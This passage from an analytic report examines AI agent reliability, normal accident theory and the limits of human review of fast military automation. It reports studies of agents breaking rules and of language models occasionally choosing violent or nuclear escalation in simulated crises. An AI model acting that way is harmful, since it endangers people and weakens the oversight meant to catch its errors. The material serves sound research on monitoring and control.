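Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. None of the tasks was military. The team ran each task five times under the same conditions, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced tool failures with a probability of 20%. It also asked the agents how confident they were in their work and used another language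 model to check whether they had broken rules.

The team used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its performance. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

Outcome consistency, one of the consistency measures, differs from accuracy. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its attempts, it scores (2p − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half scores zero. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Consistent failures are easier to find in testing, but every copy of the system would share them, and an enemy who found one could exploit it repeatedly.

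Accuracy rose faster than reliability. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's results, the least accurate agent solved 17% of its tasks and the most accurate solved 80%. Their overall reliability scores, which leave out safety, were 0.69 and 0.85. On the research tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled technical faults well, but several did noticeably worse when the team reworded the instructions.

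Newer models are better at estimating how often they will succeed overall. On the research tasks, however, they are not clearly better at identifying which tasks they will get wrong, and some recent ones are worse. A force that sends only doubtful cases to a human reviewer needs a system that can identify its own likely errors. Otherwise, the most serious errors may be among the cases no human reviews.

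Other measurements from 2026 also show a gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. *Claw-Eval* (2026) caused up to 60% of an agent's calls to outside services to fail or stall. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, solving 56.5% of tasks all three times at the highest failure rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo but fell by nearly twice as much. These results look worse than the Princeton team's partly because *Claw-Eval* introduced more faults and required success every time. A force whose communications are under attack might face similar conditions.

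Longer tasks add to the problem. Across 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability declined more than proportionally as task complexity increased. A single attempt at a short task would not reveal this decline.

### Might greater capability shrink the tail as well?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. A system that understands its surroundings better might make fewer errors of every kind, including the gravest, and they accept that a perfect system would make none. But they say current agents are far from perfect.

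Their own data give the argument some support. The least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks and failed to solve 83%, while the most accurate broke a rule in about 1% and failed to solve 20%. Rule-breaking therefore fell proportionally much more than ordinary failure.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) also found that greater capability can improve consistency. A weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, each tried to trace faults to their causes three times per case. Luna was right in some attempts but not all in 32–36% of cases, compared with 7–8% for Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna, so Sol's main advantage was that it succeeded more consistently.

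The severity of the remaining errors shows no such steady improvement. On the Princeton tracker, where a higher score means milder violations, the most accurate agent scored 0.88. Two others that solved about 79% of their tasks scored 0.47 and 0.50, below the 0.73 of an agent that solved 28%. The best agents' scores are based on few violations, so chance may explain some of this pattern.

The scale also limits how much a grave error counts. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, as in severity-weighted risk, but they give a high-severity violation only four times the weight of a low-severity one. On that scale, System B would appear about eight times safer than System A, instead of ten times riskier. They do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99%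 of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Simulated crises provide more direct evidence of rare escalatory errors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A 2025 study of 12 newer models produced similar results, and stronger reasoning did not remove the risk. All of these models predate the current generation, and their choices in the simulations had no real consequences. The paper adds that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic choice.

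It is also uncertain how quickly rare errors might become rarer. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt a straight-line projection that would make agents completely reliable within three years, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They think agents doing high-stakes work without supervision need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern. Even at 99.999%, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make an error every ten days on average.

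The Princeton tests could not confirm such a rate. Even if an agent broke no rules in five runs of all 191 tasks, and all 955 runs counted as independent, the 3/n rule would only put its rate of rule-breaking below about one in 320. At 10,000 decisions a day, that limit would allow about 31 violations daily.

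## Why do tightly coupled systems fail even when their parts are reliable?

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though its legs, software and engines all met their specifications (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2009). As the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which was normal for the design. The engineers had programmed the software to treat such signals as a sign of landing, so it shut down the engines in mid-air. The designers had missed how the legs would affect the engine software, a problem that no amount of testing each part's error rate would have revealed.

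In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of how accidents arise from interactions between parts. If the theory is right, an armed force could cut the error rate of every component and still have accidents that nobody foresaw.

### Perrow's theory

Perrow attributes these failures to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can spread to the earlier one. In a linear system, by contrast, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end.

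In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so closely that there is little slack to stop a failure from spreading. Nobody can delay a step, change the order or substitute another method. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of normal accident theory, gives examples of all four combinations of tight or loose coupling with linear or complex interactions.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
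| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight coupling | Dam: people can understand a failure but cannot contain it | Nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread quickly |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line: failures are easy to understand, and work can wait | University: surprises are common, but staff can replace an absent teacher or reverse a decision |

Perrow puts military early warning in the same cell as the nuclear plant.

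No part is perfect, so engineers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody planned for and defeat the safeguards. People have time to work out what is happening in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one the damage spreads before they can. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because it follows from how the system is built, even though it may be very rare.

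If an accident requires three independent failures at once, halving each part's failure rate makes the accident one-eighth as likely. But no failure rate reaches zero, and a system with 1,000 parts contains about 166 million possible groups of three, far too many for anyone to examine. Better parts also don't prevent accidents like the Mars lander's, in which no part fails.

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. As Scharre recounts it, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes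 and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Meanwhile they cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled if it had happened by itself.

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) calls the accident unpreventable, but its evidence is mixed. In September 1977, operators at an Ohio plant had cut back the cooling water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging it to warn every plant with this equipment, but it did so only after the accident. Perrow replies that the industry had far too many warnings to act on. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. The new instructions also proved dangerous when another plant followed them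 a few months later. The engineers had therefore foreseen much of the accident, but their warning would have been hard to pick out beforehand.

### Central control or local discretion

Complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, small failures can combine unexpectedly, and the operators on the spot need the freedom to act because they have the best chance of understanding what is happening. Tight coupling lets failures spread quickly, so the response has to be immediate and coordinated, which requires central control because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Perrow doubts that an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, and finds no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

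Armed forces have the same problem. An air-defence crew may notice that a radar track looks odd, while only headquarters knows that talks with the other side resume in an hour. Automation mostly favours central control. Programmers and commanders write the rules beforehand, and every battery applies them at once. The force gains speed but loses the crew member who might have questioned the track, as well as the variety among human crews, which Scharre considers a protection against mass failure.

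### Coupling between two forces

An officer in a disputed strait who doubts a radar track can check a flight schedule, telephone an airport or wait for the radar's next sweep. Suppose the command instead sends the track straight to targeting software, which passes it to a missile launcher. The sensor, software and weapon are then tightly coupled, and a wrong track can lead to a launch before anyone checks it against another source.

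The opponent's systems are part of the same chain. Suppose the command's software cannot classify an approaching aircraft with confidence, so it switches a radar to a more precise mode. Software on the aircraft identifies this as the mode that guides missiles and starts jamming the radar. The command's software then classifies the jamming as a hostile act and recommends firing. Every classification is correct, so the error rate per decision would be zero.

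Unlike a nuclear plant, where everyone on the staff wants it to run safely, a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. Scharre lists the extra dangers, including hacking, false sensor data and "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a system's predictable reactions. Even without sabotage, two opposing forces cannot rehearse how their systems will interact, because neither will share its wartime software, so each can only practise against a guess at how the other's systems will behave.

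Secrecy also limits what a force can learn about its own weapons while they operate. A commander may order radio silence to achieve surprise, even if this prevents operators from watching an autonomous weapon and shutting it down, according to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. UNIDIR adds that commanders will not want their weapons to be too predictable, since predictable weapons are easier to counter. It also considers machine-learning systems likely to be tightly coupled, because many consist of a single network that people cannot easily inspect.

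Extra safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The formula for uncaught errors omits this risk, so in it another checkpoint is at worst useless. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the case. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because they trusted a second seal to hold if the first one failed, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too.

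Scharre proposes having a person approve each engagement, which loosens the coupling between one shot and the next. This did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, but people could stop the batteries afterwards, whereas an unsupervised weapon might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. UNIDIR is less confident in human operators, because as automation increases, they may see only part of what the system is doing and may be unable to diagnose unexpected behavior in time.

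### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and other researchers studied several, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and developed what became known as high reliability theory. They credited these organisations' records to constant training, learning from small failures, backups for both equipment and people, and leaders who put safety first. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. The organisations also seemed to have escaped Perrow's dilemma, because authority moved to the people on the spot when necessary, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing.

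Leveson and colleagues object that these systems were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. The carrier research took place in peacetime, when a crew could delay or divert a flight. The sailor's authority is also only to stop a landing, which leaves the aircraft safely in the air. A crew that suspects an incoming attack has no equally safe choice, since holding fire may lose the ship and firing may kill innocent people.

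War also changes an organisation's priorities. In combat, a carrier's crew must balance safe landings against speed and the aims of the wider operation. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war and found none, so the size of this effect is unknown.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses involving American nuclear forces to see whether high reliability theory or normal accident theory explained them better. In Sagan's comparison, which UNIDIR reproduces, high reliability theory treats backups as a source of safety and trial and error as an effective way to learn. Normal accident theory predicts that backups often cause accidents, and that faulty reporting and denial of responsibility prevent learning.

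Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate, according to Perrow, who was not a neutral judge. In the nuclear forces, safety often lost out to the interests of particular groups, and people failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. Leveson and colleagues admire Sagan's study but think its evidence can be read in two ways. The long list of near misses may show how lucky the United States was, or how well its defences worked, since no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. For automated conflict, Sagan's findings on learning may matter more than which theory is right. If even the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons concealed or misread their near misses, a force that relies on its incident reports to estimate its error rate will probably underestimate it.

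### How much does the theory explain?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow's own classification supports the point about scope. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which were among the most famous disasters in the years after his book, as system accidents. All four came from large, avoidable mistakes.

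The vagueness is a more serious problem for applying the theory to weapons. Perrow admitted that he might have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. His chart also predicts accident rates badly. Leveson and colleagues note that commercial aircraft, which Perrow classes as complex and tightly coupled, are remarkably safe. Mining and oil refining are dangerous, but Perrow rates mining as less risky and puts manufacturing in the safest part of the chart.

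Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling create risk, but they object that Perrow assigns these properties to whole industries, when engineers choose them for each design. Their systems approach treats safety as a property of the whole system, distinct from reliability. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, and a part can help cause such a loss even if it is reliable, meaning that it meets its specification. Reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

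Engineers who take this approach try to rule out dangerous states of the whole system, for instance by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or adding a lock that blocks a dangerous combination. They can also separate parts so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. In the strait, the command could rule that no radar change or jamming signal may by itself raise a contact's threat rating. That would stop the chain of events in the example without improving anyone's accuracy.

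This makes the problem easier to solve than Perrow suggests, but the remedy slows the system. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that looser designs are often less efficient, and a force that buys automation to act sooner has a reason to remove the slack that would make the system safe.

### The USS Vincennes and the history of the software

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

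*Machine Failing* compares several explanations, one of which closely fits Perrow's theory. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, taken from another American ship, and reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked about the old number, the system would have correctly reported a descending aircraft. High reliability theory emphasizes the crew's limited experience using Aegis under pressure. A fellow officer recalled that the tactical officer used his screen to hold sticky notes.

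The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the more important causes lay years earlier. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper, and may have confused a falling distance with a falling altitude. The Navy reviewed the software's requirements in a meeting that lasted a few hours. Its 153-page report on the disaster did not mention RCA.

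In what Ding calls the "waterfall" model, the military specifies what it wants, a contractor designs and builds it, and its users try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. As a result, confusing screens and known faults remain, and developers never learn how crews will use the system. Ding tests the theory on four cases by tracing how decisions led to outcomes, using declassified documents, interviews and archived discussions among computer specialists. The most telling evidence is a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have fixed.

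Besides the Vincennes and the Patriot, Ding examines the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. In backup mode, the ship's touch-screen controls let people at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who controlled which propeller. The Navy later found that crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, is a success. The planning software had trouble handling the number of flights, but its developers, an Air Force unit that works closely with users, fixed it within 12 hours.

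All four cases are American, and three are accidents that Ding chose partly because other writers had already used them to illustrate the rival theories. The Kabul software served a single operation. A failure there might have forced an aircraft to land in a country that would not accept its passengers, which is much less serious than shooting down an airliner. Ding also accepts that each accident had several overlapping causes, and that poor procurement may be why a force ends up with a complex and tightly coupled system.

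The cases suggest that a force could find many interaction failures before a war by letting operators try the software early and often. But the trials never include the opponent's systems, which will also interact with the software.

### What a part-by-part error rate leaves out

The formula for uncaught errors multiplies the number of decisions by an error rate. If that rate comes from testing parts separately, it omits failures caused by interactions. Suppose each decision passes through five parts, each of which is right 99.99% of the time, and an error in any part makes the decision wrong. The expected error rate would be about five in 10,000 decisions. This rate would not include the exchange between the radar and the jammer, because every part involved was right. Testing the whole chain together would reveal some interactions within a force, but not those with an opponent.

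Interactions may also increase faster than decisions. If any two decisions made on the same day could affect each other, 100 decisions form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 decisions form about 50 million, so a hundredfold rise in tempo creates about 10,000 times as many pairs. Most pairs would never interact, and good design can prevent others from interacting. If the force divided its 10,000 decisions equally among 100 fully separate sectors, much as air traffic control divides the sky, only 495,000 pairs could interact, and interactions would grow no faster than decisions.

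Perrow's theory predicts that accidents are possible, but it cannot be used to estimate how many of these pairs will cause one. In 1981, Perrow did expect another sixteen or so serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, but he did not calculate that forecast from complexity or coupling, and sixteen was also the minimum number he had counted before Three Mile Island. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a record without such accidents can never rule out a future one. A long record of this kind does limit how frequent they are likely to be, by the 3/n rule, but years of quiet patrols may never produce the combination of events that a crisis would.

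Most system accidents would probably not lead to a wider war. After gas from a chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None killed as many people, because the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wind direction and a crowded neighbourhood without warning, were missing. An accident between two automated forces would likewise need bad timing to start a wider war, such as a crisis in which neither government believes the other's explanation. The more often such accidents happen, the more likely one is to coincide with a crisis.

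## Do human checkpoints still catch errors when machines are fast and usually right?

A force that cannot predict how its systems will interact can still ask people to stop results that look wrong. The formula for uncaught errors uses a fixed catch rate for these reviewers, but the actual rate depends on what they are checking. A fast, accurate system makes errors rare and leaves less time to review each decision, and both tend to lower the share of errors that reviewers catch.

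Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because a computer does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the computer's work. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because nobody can verify in real time the decisions of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the engineers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose answer should prevail when the two disagree.

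Automation also makes operators worse at the task. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Skills also fade without practice. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no time to do this. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training.

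One remedy is to make the computer decide in a way and at a pace that the operator can follow, but a force that did this would lose much of the speed it bought the system for. Where failures develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommends reliable automatic protection. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she recommends not building the process.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation. Forty participants used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for faults, and they were supposed to catch any fault the software missed. The software detected the same share of faults throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability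 switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching faults the software missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults tried to catch faults that software missed. Of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period, the software detected 14 at its high-reliability setting and nine at its low one. Participants whose software alternated between the settings soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. When reliability was constant, the catch rate stayed low, with no significant difference between the high and low settings. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's fault detection. The participants used to constant reliability then improved, but they still did not match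 the others.

In this experiment, people checked less well because the software was predictable, whether it was good or bad. Neither setting was nearly as accurate as a system that is right 999 times in 1,000, but a highly accurate system is also predictable, since it gives reviewers hardly any reason to doubt it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made significantly more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

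Workload also mattered. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught faults very well, however reliable the software was. A force could therefore keep a checkpoint effective by giving its reviewers no other duties. The sessions lasted only half an hour, though, so it is unclear whether reviewers would stay as alert through a whole watch.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

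| Per 1,000 images | Targets in half the images | Targets in 1% of images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets present | 500 | 10 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Targets missed | 35 | 3 |

Suppose the images are a machine's recommendations and the targets are its mistakes. When mistakes fall fiftyfold, from 500 to 10, the mistakes that get past the reviewer fall only about twelvefold, from 35 to 3. If the more accurate machine also made 12 times as many recommendations, the force would be no better off. If the reviewer caught the same share of mistakes in both cases, it would take 50 times as many recommendations to cancel the gain.

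Professionals are susceptible too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the researchers think motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists had more reason to take care when they believed the patients were real.

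Detection can fall much further when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a mobile game about finding illegal items in luggage, spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared. A military reviewer who regularly corrects minor misclassifications might likewise miss a rare error that could start a clash.

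An officer checking a machine's recommendation, however, may have nothing on the screen that reveals an error, such as the outdated data that probably led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). A radiologist who looks in the right place may at least be able to see the tumour. Screeners can also study an image for as long as they like, while radar operators often have to notice a passing signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats these as different tasks.

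The prevalence effect may also depend on feedback. It arises mainly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target, and less because they become worse at seeing one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which this shift appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a target as targets grew rarer. Military reviewers may seldom find out whether a recommendation was correct, so the effect could be weaker for them. But unlike the volunteers, they start with a machine's recommendation, which suggests there is no error to find and could make them more likely to miss one.

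### How many seconds a reviewer has

The average review time available for each decision is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of decisions. If the coastal command's two officers each spend eight hours a day on review, they have 960 minutes between them. With 40 contacts, that is 24 minutes per contact, or 12 minutes from each officer if both review every contact. With 4,000 judgements, each officer has about seven seconds for each one. The command would need 200 officers for two of them to spend 12 minutes each on every judgement.

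Real forces have cut staff while raising output. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, with 20 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the corps performed about as well with it as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Keating reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the recent war with Iran. If 20 people had each spent 12 hours reviewing those targets that day, they would have had about 14 minutes of combined working time per target, compared with 24 hours for a staff of 2,000.

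These figures only illustrate the scale. The actual number of reviewers may have differed, and planners can examine many targets before a war begins. Much of the old staff's work may have been collecting and passing on information, which software can take over without reducing scrutiny. Claims about very short reviews also need care, since Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to assess targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong.

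A modest loss of time can make errors much more likely. SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005 for estimating human error in power plants, starts with a 1% chance that someone with normal time will misdiagnose a problem. If the time is barely adequate, at about two-thirds of normal, analysts multiply that chance by ten. If it is inadequate, they assume that the person will fail. An officer who normally takes six minutes to check a contact would therefore have a 10% chance of error with four minutes, and would be assumed to fail with seven seconds. The multipliers are round numbers meant for nuclear control rooms, so they can't be used to calculate how many errors military officers would catch. But judging by them, the coastal command's officers, who still catch half the errors while skimming, may be doing better than a real staff would.

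There is little direct evidence from military tasks. In an aircraft identification experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) made some rounds harder by cutting the time from ten seconds to seven and hiding more of the aircraft. In those rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after receiving advice. Because the time and the picture changed together, the result does not show how much of the increase came from having less time.

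### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn designed the experiment to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

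People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants had identified only about 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

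In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where a careful look could show that the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

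This is encouraging, since a person who takes account of a system's reliability should be a better checkpoint than one who trusts every system equally. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the result, but they cannot prove it, because the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets may have differed from them before arriving at West Point. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) were less hopeful. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it.

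The test was also easier on reviewers than many military systems would be. Participants made up their own minds before seeing the advice, whereas an officer often sees the machine's recommendation first. About half the advice was wrong, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, so we can't tell from this experiment how often cadets would catch a single error in 1,000 recommendations.

A well-trained officer cannot compensate for poor procedures. Kahn and colleagues warn that an armed force could instruct its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews in 2003. Intelligence work can also hide a system's weaknesses. A false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo almost led US forces to board the ship. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, later told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to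 pass on their uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. A commander who receives only the conclusion is not told how reliable it is and so cannot allow for that.

### What raises the catch rate

Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they have not looked at. Recording people on video made them better at finding targets overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

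Planted test cases work better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the images. In one block of trials, the researchers added 50 extra images and gave the right answer after each one. For about half the students, every extra image contained a T, and for the others only half did. Both groups found more of the real targets in that block, without raising more false alarms. Many countries require airports to insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

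A command could plant known errors among its system's recommendations in the same way. To raise the share of errors from 0.1% to 10%, it would have to add 440 planted cases to its 4,000 daily judgements, increasing the workload by 11%. But when Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted cases contained it. Planted errors would thus help reviewers find familiar mistakes more than strange ones that nobody thought to plant. Bainbridge also warns that operators will stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially increases its failures.

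A second reviewer may help as much as inserted test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection more than a second reader did. But having a second reviewer check every decision doubles the work or halves the time each reviewer can spend on each one.

Selective review gives people more time per case and makes errors more common among the cases they see. Of the coastal command's 4,000 daily judgements, four are wrong. Suppose the system sends the officers only the 200 judgements it is least sure of, and these include three of the four errors. Errors now make up 1.5% of the officers' cases instead of 0.1%, and each officer has over two minutes per case instead of seven seconds. If they catch 90% of the errors they see, they stop 2.7 of the four, or 68%, compared with half when they skimmed everything. But if the 200 cases contain only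 two of the errors, the officers stop only 45% of the total and would do better to skim everything.

Recent AI agents have not clearly become better at recognising their own errors, so the command could select cases for review by their possible consequences rather than by the system's confidence. For example, it could send the officers every recommendation to fire and every contact near a border. The officers would still miss an error in a routine classification that looked harmless until later.

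None of these measures seems likely to restore the command's original safety. Before automation, 0.04 errors a day got past the officers. To match that with four errors a day, they would have to catch 99% of them. The radiologists caught 88% of cancers, even when half the cases had cancer and no patients were waiting.

### When review adds errors

Human review can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. People may also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as an example, because its crew rejected correct information from the Aegis system. In their own experiment, they report that cadets and civilians both failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure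 may include many people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it does not show how often people reject good advice.

A more accurate system makes more correct decisions that reviewers can wrongly overrule. When there was no target, the students in Becker and colleagues' first experiment reported one only 1.1% of the time. If the coastal command's officers wrongly overruled the system at that rate, they would turn about 44 of its 3,996 correct judgements a day into errors while correcting two of its four errors, so the system would be more accurate without them.

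It might not be safer, because the harm depends on what the officers are allowed to do. If they can only veto a recommendation to fire, most of their mistakes will cause unnecessary delays, although holding fire during a real attack could lead to deaths. If they can also relabel a harmless contact as hostile, some of the 44 mistakes could cause the escalation that the review was meant to prevent. The command could avoid this by letting officers stop an attack at once but requiring independent evidence before they raise a contact's threat rating.

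## Do faster AI agents also detect and reverse their own errors faster?

Software that reviews decisions can speed up along with the software that makes them, whereas human reviewers fall behind as decisions multiply. If a force decides 100 times faster and also discovers each error 100 times sooner, it makes the same number of decisions between an error and its discovery as before.

The quantity that matters is therefore:

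decisions made before detection = decision rate × detection delay

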